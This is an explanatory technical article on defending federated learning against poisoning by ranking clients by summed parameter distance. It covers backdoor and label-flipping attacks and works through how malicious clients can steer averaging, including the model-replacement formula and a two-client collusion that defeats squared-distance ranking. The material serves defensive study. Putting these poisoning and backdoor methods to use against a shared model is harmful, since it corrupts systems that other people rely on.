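# Distance-based client selection in federated learning: ranking clients by summed parameter distance to resist poisoning

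## What is distance-based client selection, and what is it meant to stop?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, called clients, such as phones or hospital computers. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server combines the copies into a shared global model. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check whether a client trained properly, or trained at all. Distance-based client selection is a defence against clients that exploit this. The server measures how far each client's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are from those of the other clients, ranks the clients by these distances, and builds the next global model only from the clients closest to the rest.

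### One round of federated averaging

The usual starting point is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of a round the server draws n clients at random and broadcasts the current global parameters, a vector wₜ of d numbers. Even a small image classifier in that paper had d = 1,663,370. Each client starts from wₜ and makes one or more passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error. It then uploads the result, wᵢ, and the server averages what it has received:

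wₜ₊₁ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by its number of training examples. A server can hardly verify that number, so *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain mean, as many others do.

Averaging two neural networks parameter by parameter may not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate samples of 600 images. The average of two networks performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In FedAvg, all clients start each round from the same parameters, wₜ.

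The common start also simplifies the measurement of distance. A client's update is the change that its training made, uᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ. For any two clients the starting point cancels:

wᵢ − wⱼ = (wₜ + uᵢ) − (wₜ + uⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ

The distance between two clients' parameters therefore equals the distance between their updates, so ranking clients by either distance gives the same order. If each client takes a single training step at the same step size, each update is the same multiple of that client's gradient (the direction of steepest change in the error), so results about distances between gradients also apply. The equality fails for measures based on angles, because adding the same large vector wₜ to two updates reduces the angle between them. It also fails if the server accepts late uploads from clients that started from an older global model.

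### Why a plain average fails

An honest client trains as instructed on its own data. A malicious client may send any parameters it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one malicious client is enough to control an average completely. Suppose an attacker wants the global model to become some vector U, and controls client n. The client sends

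wₙ = nU − (w₁ + … + wₙ₋₁)

and the average comes out as exactly U. With ten clients, if nine honest ones send the value 1 for some parameter and the attacker wants −5, the tenth sends −59. Unequal weights give no protection: the proof covers every fixed weighting in which no client has weight zero.

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else sent, but an approximate version works without that knowledge. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the model-replacement attack, which relies on honest updates nearly cancelling once training has almost converged. The attacker can then send wₜ + n(U − wₜ) without seeing any other upload, and the average will be close to U.

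Vectors this large are easy to spot, and a limit on the size of updates might be enough to stop them. A malicious client can also do serious harm with an update of ordinary size, which such a limit would not catch.

### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the global model through false training data or false parameters. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples and then lets training run as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters directly, as in the calculation above. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom, because the uploaded vector need not come from training.

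Attacks also differ in purpose. Untargeted attacks lower the model's overall accuracy or stop it from converging, while targeted attacks make it fail only on particular inputs. Label flipping, a common form of data poisoning, relabels the training examples of one class as another, so that the model learns to confuse the two. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a few coloured pixels, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to images containing the trigger and behaves normally on other images.

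In *LiBRA*, Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured what such attacks do to undefended averaging. They used two standard ten-class sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), and made two of the ten clients in every round malicious. The malicious clients trained on poisoned data and did not enlarge their updates. After 100 rounds, triggers of one or nine pixels worked on 94% to 99.96% of the attacked test images. The models still classified 82% to 90% of ordinary images correctly, so an operator who watched only ordinary accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

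Averaging does weaken some attacks. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that it can dilute poisoned labels until they have little effect. The results of Tijani and colleagues only partly support this. Flipping the labels of a single class succeeded on 29% of the attacked images with one CIFAR-10 network, on 47% with another and on 75% with Fashion-MNIST. Dilution is evidently too unreliable to count as a defence, and it gave almost no protection against the pixel triggers.

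### The threat model

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable and that at most f of the n clients in a round are malicious. The malicious clients can collude, and they know the server's rule and every vector that the honest clients send. The literature calls such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that fail in arbitrary ways, and the definition covers accidents such as a faulty processor as well as attacks. Zhang and colleagues allow an adversary to corrupt fewer than half the clients, including their data and training. A method that compares clients only with one another needs some such limit, because a malicious majority could form the tightest group itself.

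Few real attackers have complete knowledge of the system. Raj and colleagues distinguish attackers with no knowledge, partial knowledge and complete knowledge, and note that an attacker can learn more by watching successive rounds. One person can also register many false clients, a Sybil attack, which makes collusion easy. Assuming an attacker with complete knowledge is useful in proofs, since a rule that withstands that attacker also withstands those who know less. Experiments often assume weaker attackers. The malicious clients in *LiBRA*, for example, make no attempt to evade the selection rule.

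The number f also applies to a single round, while an operator is more likely to have a guess about the whole population. Tijani and colleagues use 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, and arrange each draw of ten to include exactly two malicious clients. If the draws were purely random, about 48% of rounds would include three or more. A server that set f = 2 based on such an experiment would therefore often face more malicious clients than it assumed.

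### Selecting whole clients after upload

"Client selection" more often means choosing which clients will train. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) survey such methods in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*. Most are designed for speed, low energy use or fairness. FedCS, for example, leaves out clients whose estimated training time exceeds a threshold. Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila (2023) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* that defences against poisoning come later in the round, because the server needs the uploads before it can look for anomalies in them. The server therefore draws n clients, waits for all of them to train, and keeps the uploads from m, wasting the work of the other n − m.

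A different family of defences keeps every client and limits the effect of extreme values separately for each parameter. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values for each of the d parameters. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for some parameter. With f = 1, the trimmed mean discards 0.9 and 50 and returns 1.1, which is also the median. For the next parameter, it may discard the values of two other clients. Probably no client sent the resulting vector, and a malicious client can influence it wherever its values are not extreme.

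Distance-based selection accepts or rejects a client's whole parameter vector, so small deviations add up. If a client differs from its peers by 0.001 in each of a million parameters, no single coordinate reveals the problem, but its Euclidean distance from each peer is 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, which may be large compared with the distances between honest clients.

*LiBRA* directly tests the coordinate-wise rules. Both did reasonably well against label flipping, holding its success rate to between 11% and 26%. They failed in every test against the pixel triggers, which had success rates of 86% to 99.97%, even though the trimmed mean dropped eight of the ten values for every parameter. The backdoor presumably survives because the malicious values are seldom the extreme ones. These results come from one random seed and from clients with similar data, so the exact percentages deserve less weight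 than the large gap between the two kinds of attack.

### Similar and heterogeneous data

How far apart honest clients' parameters are depends on their training data. Client data are identically distributed if every client's examples come from the same source in the same proportions, as when an experimenter randomly divides a dataset among the clients. In that case, McMahan and colleagues note, a model's error on one client's data equals, in expectation, its error over all clients' data. Heterogeneous data, which many papers call non-IID, come from different distributions. The best model for one client may then be a poor model for another, and an honest client with unusual data can look suspicious.

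Experiments mostly create heterogeneity through label skew, where clients hold the classes in different proportions. An early method sorts the dataset by label, cuts it into blocks and gives each client two blocks. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, made the skew adjustable. They draw each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of fractions that sum to one, with a parameter α. Clients approach the same mix of classes as α grows towards infinity, and each ends up with a single class as α shrinks towards zero. Skew lowers accuracy even without an attacker. In their most extreme settings on CIFAR-10, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for a model trained centrally. An experiment on skewed data therefore needs an attack-free run for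 comparison.

The same value of α can produce different amounts of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so with ten equally common classes, α = 0.5 gives each class a weight of 0.05. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α and describes 0.5 as severe skew, though this equals a much milder α = 5 on Hsu and colleagues' scale. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) splits each class's examples among the clients separately, which also makes the datasets unequal in size. Under that scheme, α = 0.05 leaves a client with two or three classes.

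### How experiments measure success

Five measures recur in the experiments on distance-based selection.

| Measure | Definition | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary test inputs that the global model classifies correctly | 100% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked test inputs on which the global model gives the attacker's chosen answer | At or below the level of chance |
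| Malicious clients admitted | Number of malicious clients among the m that the server keeps | 0 |
| Honest clients rejected | Number of honest clients among the n − m that the server discards | Depends on m |
| Detection AUC | Probability that a random malicious client ranks as more distant than a random honest one | 1 (0.5 is chance) |

An attack success rate of 10% on a ten-class task usually means that the backdoor has failed, since a model that ignores the trigger will still give the attacker's answer for about a tenth of the images. Tijani and colleagues count the rounds in which at least one malicious client was selected. They also report the malicious fraction of the selected clients, which they call precision@m (lower is better, despite the name).

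The server rejects some honest clients simply because it keeps too few to include them all. If it keeps three clients out of ten and two are malicious, even a perfect ranking rejects five honest ones. The number of honest clients rejected matters less than whether the same ones are rejected round after round.

Detection AUC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but the server uses only the top of it, where the closest clients are. If two of ten clients are malicious and only one honest client is more distant than they are, the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875, yet a server that keeps the three closest clients admits no malicious ones. The opposite error, a high average AUC even though the server has selected a malicious client, is more dangerous. An average AUC of 0.995 over 100 rounds is compatible with one round in which a malicious client ranked as the closest, and if the server keeps only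 one client per round, that client's parameters become the global model.

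## Why would honest clients' models lie closer together?

Honest clients start each round from the same parameters and, if their data are similar, train towards the same goal. Their updates should then differ only because of chance differences in which examples each client holds and the order it uses them in. A malicious client has a different goal, so its parameters should end up elsewhere. A simple model of the noise shows when this expectation fails.

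### A common direction plus noise

Suppose every honest client's update is uᵢ = g + eᵢ, where g is the same for all honest clients and eᵢ is random noise with mean zero, independent across clients. Let s² be the total variance of the noise, which is the expected value of ‖eᵢ‖². Blanchard and colleagues assume this for single training steps. In their notation, g is the true gradient and s² = dσ², where σ² is the average variance per parameter.

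For two honest clients the common direction cancels:

E‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = E‖eᵢ‖² + E‖eⱼ‖² − 2E⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ = 2s²

The last term is zero because the two noises are independent. If a malicious client sends a fixed update B, chosen without knowledge of eᵢ, its expected squared distance from an honest client is

E‖uᵢ − B‖² = s² + ‖B − g‖²

Neither formula requires a normal distribution. *Cronus* (2019) describes Krum, Blanchard and colleagues' selection rule, as assuming normally distributed updates, but their proof requires only that honest updates be independent and identically distributed, with mean g and sufficiently small variance.

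The malicious update is farther from the honest clients than they are from each other if ‖B − g‖ is greater than s. If s = 1, honest pairs have an average squared distance of 2. A malicious update at distance 3 from g has an average squared distance of 10 from the honest clients, so it stands out. At distance 0.5 from g, that average is only 1.25, so the malicious client looks more typical than any honest one.

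That last result follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Each honest update lies about s away from g in its own random direction, and in many dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular. Two honest updates are therefore about √2 s apart, the hypotenuse of a right triangle with two sides of length s, while a vector at g is only about s from each of them. Distance-based selection favours updates close to g, and noise keeps honest updates away from it.

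### Noise in the malicious update

A fixed B suits an attacker who writes the parameters directly. A malicious client that trains normally on poisoned data has noise of its own. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) represents such an update as g + b + noise, where b is a constant bias, the effect of the poison. If the malicious noise has total variance r² and is independent of the honest noise, the expected squared distance from an honest client becomes

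s² + r² + ‖b‖²

With r = s, this exceeds 2s² for any nonzero bias. Ordinary data poisoning therefore puts a client farther out on average, though perhaps not by much. To get closer than an honest client, the attacker must bring r² + ‖b‖² below s², which requires removing noise, for example by averaging several training runs before adding the poison.

Towards the end of training, the central position is easier to reach. *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models honest updates at this stage as random perturbations around zero, so g = 0. Any fixed malicious update shorter than s is then closer, on average, to the honest clients than they are to each other. A client that did no training and returned the global model unchanged would get the best score. It would be harmless, but its score would not reflect the quality of its work.

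If every distance shrinks by the same factor, the ranking does not change. Shrinking therefore cannot be the reason for the late-stage failure in Che and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that distance-based defences must fail late in training because all updates shrink and the distances between them collapse. The ranking depends on the ratio of ‖B − g‖ to s, so a late-stage failure requires the malicious deviation to shrink faster than the honest noise.

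### What high dimension does to distances

The formulas so far give averages, but with many parameters the distance between two clients in a single round is rarely far from the average. A squared distance is a sum of d terms, one per parameter, and if the terms are independent, their random errors mostly cancel. For normal noise of equal variance in every parameter, the squared distance between two honest clients has mean 2s² and standard deviation s²√(8/d). For the classifier with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained, the standard deviation is 0.11% of the mean, so all honest pairs are practically the same distance apart.

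This concentration makes the boundary at ‖B − g‖ = s sharp. A fixed malicious update at 1.01s from g has an expected squared distance of 2.0201s² from an honest client, about nine standard deviations above the 2s² expected between two honest clients. At 0.99s, the malicious update is closer by about the same amount. If a client has the same noise as the honest ones, a bias of length 0.1s adds 0.01s² to the expected squared distance, which is more than four standard deviations.

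Real networks are unlikely to be so regular, because the noise in different parameters is correlated and some parameters vary far more than others. The relevant number is then an effective dimension, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the noise were spread equally over only 100 directions, the standard deviation would be 14% of the mean, too large for any of the small differences above to be visible.

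Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, state that Euclidean distance becomes meaningless in high dimensions. They rely on a theorem by Beyer and colleagues. It applies to random points whose lengths vary less and less relative to their average as the dimension d grows, and it shows that the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest distance, tends to zero. But the theorem describes points from a single distribution, which here means the honest clients. It does not imply that a malicious client with a different expected distance becomes indistinguishable from them. Such a client is easier to distinguish when the honest distances bunch together.

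Huang and colleagues recommend Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, because the gap between the largest and smallest distances grows as √d, while for Euclidean distance it stays roughly constant. But the distances themselves also grow, in proportion to d for Manhattan and √d for Euclidean, so the relative gap shrinks as 1/√d for both. Manhattan distance may still work better against particular attacks, but this argument does not establish that.

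High dimension makes poisoning harder to detect when it affects few parameters. Suppose a backdoor shifts 1,000 of the 1,663,370 parameters by one standard deviation σ each, and the malicious client is otherwise as noisy as an honest one. The shift adds 1,000σ² to the squared distance. This is too small to stand out, because the squared distance over all the parameters has a standard deviation of about 3,650σ². Over the 1,000 affected parameters alone, the standard deviation would be only 89σ², and the same increase would be more than eleven standard deviations.

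Zhang, Su and Sun (2022), in *Dim-Krum*, derive the corresponding error probabilities. For a single parameter with normal noise, a poisoned value shifted by δ is closer to the honest mean than an independent honest value with probability

2Φ(δ/√2σ) × Φ(−δ/√2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% with no shift, 36% for a shift of one σ and 3% for three. Over a set of parameters, with squared deviations added up, they prove that the error probability is less than

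4 Σ σᵢ²(σᵢ² + δᵢ²) / (Σ δᵢ²)²

If every parameter shifts by a tenth of σ, this bound is useless with a thousand parameters but falls to about 2.4% with 1,663,370. Parameters that don't shift increase only the numerator, so including them weakens the bound.

### Batch size and local training

Training with larger batches reduces the noise. At each step, a client averages the gradients from a batch, which is a small random sample of its examples. As Blanchard and colleagues note, averaging divides the standard deviation by the square root of the batch size, so increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 halves s for a client that takes one step.

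Federated clients usually take many steps on a limited dataset, which introduces a second source of noise. Let a client have N examples and take K steps of size η on batches of q examples drawn with replacement, and let τ² be the total variance of a single example's gradient. As long as the parameters move so little that the gradients barely change,

s² ≈ η²τ²(K/q + K²/N)

The K/q term comes from the random choice of batches and partly averages out over the steps. The K²/N term comes from the client's dataset, which differs by chance from everyone else's and pushes every step the same way. The two terms are equal when Kq = N, which is about one pass over the data. After ten passes, the dataset term is ten times as large as the batch term. Tijani and colleagues used ten passes with batches of 32.

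More steps increase s, then, but they also increase the effect of the poison. If a poisoned dataset changes the average gradient by a vector of length D, the bias after K steps has length ηKD, and

(‖b‖/s)² ≈ D² / (τ²(1/(Kq) + 1/N))

Kq is the number of examples the client has processed, counting repeats. The poison stands out more as that number grows, but the ratio can never exceed D²N/τ². Beyond a few passes, only more data per client would help. Long local training may make the poison stand out less, since the approximation breaks down as the networks' parameters change, and small differences can send the networks along different training paths.

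### Separation as an assumption about a round

Average distances do not guarantee that a particular round is safe. Tijani and colleagues therefore state a condition on the actual distances in a round, which they call γ-separability. A round is γ-separable if some Δ > 0 exists such that

- any two honest clients are at most Δ apart
- any honest client and any malicious client are at least (1 + γ)Δ apart

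The distances may be between parameters or between other descriptions of the clients. When γ is positive, the closest honest-malicious pair is farther apart than the most distant honest pair by a margin of γ. The definition does not limit the distances between malicious clients, which may be identical or very far apart.

If three honest clients have pairwise distances of 4, 5 and 5, and a malicious client is at distances 6, 7 and 9 from them, then Δ = 5 and γ = 0.2. If one honest client has unusual data and lies 8 from another, Δ is at least 8, and no positive γ exists even though the malicious client has not moved. The condition depends on the most distant pair of honest clients, so one unusual honest client can break it for the whole round. A ranking may still put the malicious client last in such a round, because separation is sufficient but not necessary for a good ranking.

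The noise model gives an idea of how much separation asks for. With nearly constant distances, Δ is about √2 × s, and a fixed malicious update satisfies the condition if

‖B − g‖ ≥ s√(2(1 + γ)² − 1)

Tijani and colleagues need a margin γ of about 0.1 to prove that a nearest-neighbour rule picks an honest client when two of ten clients are malicious. At γ = 0.1, B must be at least 1.19s from g. If honest clients have different directions gᵢ and gⱼ, their expected squared distance also includes ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² (*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, 2025), so the malicious client must be even farther away.

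Nothing in federated training enforces separation. Careful training with plenty of data can make Δ small, but a malicious client doesn't have to follow any training procedure. In *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), clients send short summary vectors instead of parameters. The paper derives a radius within which all the honest vectors lie with high probability, and part of this radius shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the smallest client's number of examples. But it only assumes that the malicious vectors lie within a certain distance of some other point, and an attacker who knows the rule has every reason to violate that assumption.

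### Measured distances

Whether attacks leave a gap in practice has to be measured. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigation of poisoning attack in federated learning by using historical distance detection*, compared the Euclidean distances between honest models with those between malicious and honest models. Their defence uses the difference and combines each round's detection results with those of the previous round. In later measurements, the pattern depended heavily on the attack.

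Zhang, Su and Sun compared backdoors in image and text classifiers. For each client, they summed the Euclidean distances to roughly the closest half of the clients, then divided the malicious client's sum by the median client's. The ratio was far above 1 for image backdoors but below 1 for text backdoors, so in the text case the malicious client was closer to its neighbours than a typical client was. If the malicious updates had been as noisy as the honest ones, a bias could only have raised the average ratio, so a ratio below 1 suggests that they were less noisy and therefore closer to the centre. With one malicious client in ten, most of the text attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against most defences.

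The text ratio rose above 1 when it was computed using only the parameters in which the malicious client deviated most from the average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any client, honest or not, appears more distant on the parameters where it deviates most. *FL-OA* (2026) similarly reports that similarities computed on the most important parameters distinguished seven honest devices from three malicious ones better than similarities computed on all parameters. That comparison used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and measured angles, so it only indirectly supports a claim about distances.

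Other studies disagree about whether the honest group is tighter. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), which has several servers run the same training job, found the least variance among the distances between honest models. It assumes that malicious servers do not collude and that each plants a different backdoor, which scatters their models. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) also found honest clients in a dense neighbourhood, with malicious ones spread around it at varying distances, but it compared the models' internal representations of inputs rather than their parameters. It identifies the malicious clients nearest the honest group as the hardest to detect by distance.

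*STAR-FL* (2026) found the opposite in updates to a network's final layer, where honest updates differed widely and malicious ones were nearly uniform. Its defence therefore treats the more uniform cluster as malicious. Malicious clients that are close to each other can still be far from the honest ones. If two of ten clients are malicious, only one of the nine distances in a malicious client's total-distance score is to the other malicious client. Widely scattered honest clients are a greater concern because they make Δ large.

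The evidence also conflicts on when in training malicious clients are hardest to detect. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025), which studied models that detect which radio channels are in use, found detection hardest in the early rounds. Honest models differed so much in those rounds that the detector missed attacks on one channel in sixteen, but it became effective as training converged. Che and colleagues report the reverse for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, with two of ten clients flipping labels between dogs and cats. They tested Multi-Krum, which averages several clients with low nearest-neighbour scores. In rounds 21 to 50, the attack succeeded on 41.97% of the attacked images under Multi-Krum and 47.12% under plain averaging. They conclude that nearly half of the malicious updates escaped detection, but the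 attack success rate measures misclassified images, not admitted clients. A classifier with an overall accuracy of about 61% would also mistake some dogs for cats without any attack. Their t-SNE plots show malicious and honest updates apart in round 5 and mixed in round 45, but t-SNE does not preserve distances.

Tijani and colleagues tested how well the ranking detects malicious clients when clients have similar data. They recorded every client's update over 100 rounds under the nine-pixel backdoor and ranked the clients by their summed parameter distance to their nearest peers. The average detection AUC was between 0.993 and 1.000 for all three networks, so a collapse late in training is unlikely, at least when the malicious clients do not try to stay close to the honest ones. However, a high AUC does not establish separation, because the summed distances can rank every client correctly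 even if one honest pair is farther apart than some honest-malicious pair.

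## How does ranking by total distance work, and can colluding clients win it?

In the simplest distance ranking, the server adds up each client's distances to all the other clients in the round and treats clients with low totals as trustworthy. If the server squares the distances before adding them, two colluding clients can make it select any parameters they like. A malicious client can still win if the server adds plain distances, but only by staying fairly close to the honest clients. Some descriptions of the method don't make clear which version they mean.

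### From distances to a new global model

Once all n clients have uploaded their parameters, the server takes four steps.

1. It computes the distance ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ between every pair of clients and enters the results in an n × n matrix.
2. It adds up each row. The sum of row i is client i's total-distance score, Tᵢ = ‖wᵢ − w₁‖ + ‖wᵢ − w₂‖ + … + ‖wᵢ − wₙ‖.
3. It sorts the clients by score and keeps the m lowest.
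4. It averages the m parameter vectors to get the next global model.

The matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so ten clients require only 45 distances. The client with the lowest score is the medoid. If m = 1, the medoid's parameters become the global model.

The score itself does not depend on f, the assumed maximum number of malicious clients. The server needs f only to choose m. If f malicious clients are present and the server keeps more than n − f clients, it must admit at least one of them, so m should be at most n − f. A smaller m leaves room for errors in the ranking, but the average then contains more noise. If honest updates have independent noise of total variance s², the average of m randomly chosen ones has variance s²/m. With ten clients and f = 2, keeping eight instead of three would cut the variance from s²/3 to s²/8, but the ranking would then have to be perfect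 to exclude both malicious clients. (Central clients are not a random choice, so these variances are only approximate.)

### Seven clients on a line

Suppose seven clients, two of them malicious, train a model with a single parameter. The honest clients send −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The malicious clients send 6 and 8 in one round, and 16.67 and 100 in another.

| Client | Plain score, attack at 6 and 8 | Squared score, attack at 6 and 8 | Plain score, attack at 16.67 and 100 | Squared score, attack at 16.67 and 100 |
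|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, −1 | 21 | 137.5 | 123.7 | 10,521 |
| Honest, −0.5 | 18.5 | 118.25 | 121.2 | 10,399 |
| Honest, 0 | 17 | 102.5 | 119.7 | 10,280 |
| Honest, 0.5 | 16.5 | 90.25 | 119.2 | 10,165 |
| Honest, 1 | 17 | 81.5 | 119.7 | 10,054 |
| Malicious, 6 or 16.67 | 32 | 186.5 | 166.7 | 8,336 |
| Malicious, 8 or 100 | 42 | 326.5 | 583.3 | 56,947 |

With the malicious clients at 6 and 8, both scores rank the five honest clients first. The top-ranked client under the plain score is at 0.5, the median of the seven values. Under the squared score, it is at 1, the honest value nearest to the malicious ones.

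When the malicious clients move to 16.67 and 100, the plain score still ranks all five honest clients first, but the squared score now puts the malicious client at 16.67 at the top. If the server keeps three clients, the new parameter is 0.5 with the plain score but 6.06 with the squared score, which is far outside the honest range.

The client at 16.67 is 15.67 farther than the client at 1 from each of the five honest values, which adds 78.3 to its plain score. It is also 15.67 closer to each of the two malicious values, which subtracts only 31.3. The five honest clients outweigh the two malicious ones however far away the client at 100 moves. With squared distances, the extra distance from the honest clients adds 1,384, but being closer to the client at 100 alone subtracts 2,857. A client's influence on the squared score grows with its distance, so one very remote client can outweigh several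 nearby ones.

The example also shows why the server should sort the clients only once. For the nearest-neighbour score, Tijani and colleagues admit one client, remove it from the pool and score the remaining clients again. If the server did this with plain total distances, each honest client it admitted would raise the share of malicious clients in the pool. On a line, the client with the lowest score is a median of the remaining values. After the server has admitted 0.5, 0 and 1, the values −1, −0.5, 16.67 and 100 remain, and −0.5 ties with 16.67. The server therefore admits the malicious client at 16.67 by the fifth choice at the latest, whereas a single sort would have ranked it sixth. Repeated scoring keeps an honest majority in every pass only if n − m + 1 is greater than 2f.

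### Why two colluders can win with squared distances

The squared total-distance score has a simple form. Let w̄ be the mean of all n vectors, including the malicious ones. Then

‖wᵢ − w₁‖² + … + ‖wᵢ − wₙ‖² = n‖wᵢ − w̄‖² + V

where V = ‖w₁ − w̄‖² + … + ‖wₙ − w̄‖² is the same for every client. To derive this, write wᵢ − wⱼ as (wᵢ − w̄) − (wⱼ − w̄) and expand the square. The cross terms add up to zero because deviations from a mean always do.

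Ranking clients by the squared score is therefore the same as ranking them by their distance from the plain average. A single malicious client can move that average anywhere, and a second can then submit a value equal to it. In the example, the seven values 16.67, 100, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 have a mean of 16.67, so the malicious client at 16.67 gets the lowest possible score.

The attacker can also choose which vector wins. To make the server select a vector U, one malicious client sends U and the other sends (n − 1)U − H, where H is the sum of the honest vectors. All n vectors then add up to nU, so their mean is exactly U. In the seven-client example, H = 0, so an attacker who wants −5 sends −5 and −30. If the server keeps only one client, the attacker controls the result completely, as with a plain average. Keeping more clients mixes U with honest vectors, but the attacker can compensate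 by choosing a more extreme U. The attacker doesn't need to know H exactly, because U wins as long as it is closer to the mean than any honest vector is.

A malicious client acting alone cannot rank first while far from the honest clients' mean. If it is a distance R from the mean of the n − 1 honest clients, it shifts the overall mean by only R/n and is still (n − 1)R/n away from it. It can rank first only if R is at most n/(n − 2) times the distance between the honest mean and the honest client closest to it. With ten clients, that factor is 1.25.

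Blanchard and colleagues identified this weakness in 2017, but their wording has caused some confusion. In their introduction, they describe a rule that minimises "the sum of the distances to every other vector" and conclude that it tolerates only one malicious client. Their detailed argument later in the paper uses squared distances. In that argument, up to f − 1 malicious clients move the mean far from the honest vectors and another malicious client proposes that mean, which the rule selects because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. The mean does not generally minimise the sum of plain distances, so the argument does not show that ranking by plain total distance fails. Tijani and colleagues repeat the warning for squared distances, where it is correct. Krum, the remedy Blanchard and colleagues propose, leaves each client's most distant peers out of the sum.

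Limiting the length of updates would weaken the attack. If f − 1 malicious clients can move at most a distance L from the honest mean, the remaining malicious client can be at most (f − 1)L/(n − 1) from the honest mean while staying at the overall mean. With ten clients and f = 2, this is a ninth of L.

### Which score do published methods use?

Several federated methods include every client in the total, but methods with the same name can define it differently. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, define GeoMed as the medoid, the client with the smallest sum of plain distances to the others. They note that nobody has formally proved GeoMed resilient in Blanchard and colleagues' sense, which requires the expected result to point in roughly the same direction as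 the true gradient.

*Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) also uses the name GeoMed for a rule that selects one client, but its formula squares the distances. As printed, the rule therefore selects the client closest to the plain average, and two colluders can defeat it. The paper divides clients into separate pools and assumes that malicious clients in the same pool collude and know the selection rule, which is all they need for the attack. Its experiments test label flipping and a fixed-pattern backdoor. Neither is designed to place a client at the average, so good results against them would not show that the rule withstands the collusion the paper assumes.

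*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) uses "GeoMed" for the geometric median, the vector with the smallest sum of plain distances to all the uploads. This vector can lie anywhere in the parameter space and usually differs from every client's upload. It has no closed-form formula, but an algorithm can approximate it in nearly linear time. Comparing results for "GeoMed" therefore requires checking which of the three rules each experiment used.

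### How far can malicious clients move the medoid?

With plain distances, an honest majority limits how far the medoid can be from the honest clients. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, express the limit in terms of the smallest ball that contains all the honest vectors. If this ball has centre C and radius r, the medoid is at most

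(3n − 2f)/(n − 2f) × r

from C. With ten clients and f = 2, the limit is 4.33 radii. It holds for any positions the malicious clients choose and requires no assumption about how the honest updates are distributed.

The proof compares the medoid with any honest client h. Let D be the medoid's distance from C, and suppose exactly f clients are malicious.

- Every honest vector lies within r of C, so the medoid is at least D − r from each of the n − f honest clients.
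- Client h is at most 2r from each honest client, because two points in a ball of radius r are never farther apart.
- Client h is at most D + r from the medoid. By the triangle inequality, its distance from any malicious client is therefore at most D + r more than the medoid's distance from that client.

The medoid's total cannot exceed h's total. The medoid's distances to the malicious clients appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

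(n − f)(D − r) ≤ 2r(n − f) + f(D + r)

Distant helpers have little effect on the ranking because most of what they add to the scores cancels when two clients are compared. A malicious client at a distance of a million adds about a million to everyone's score, but the amounts it adds to any two clients' scores cannot differ by more than the distance between those two clients.

A stricter guarantee would require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Cambus and colleagues explain that this is possible only if f < n/(d + 1). For the classifier with 1,663,370 parameters that McMahan and colleagues trained, tolerating one malicious client would require more than 1.6 million clients in the round.

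Other rules have smaller limits than the medoid. For ten clients and f = 2, Cambus and colleagues' formulas give limits of 2.67 radii for the geometric median and 1.5 for minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the set of n − f vectors with the smallest maximum pairwise distance. These are upper limits on error, not typical errors, so they do not show that the medoid does worse in practice.

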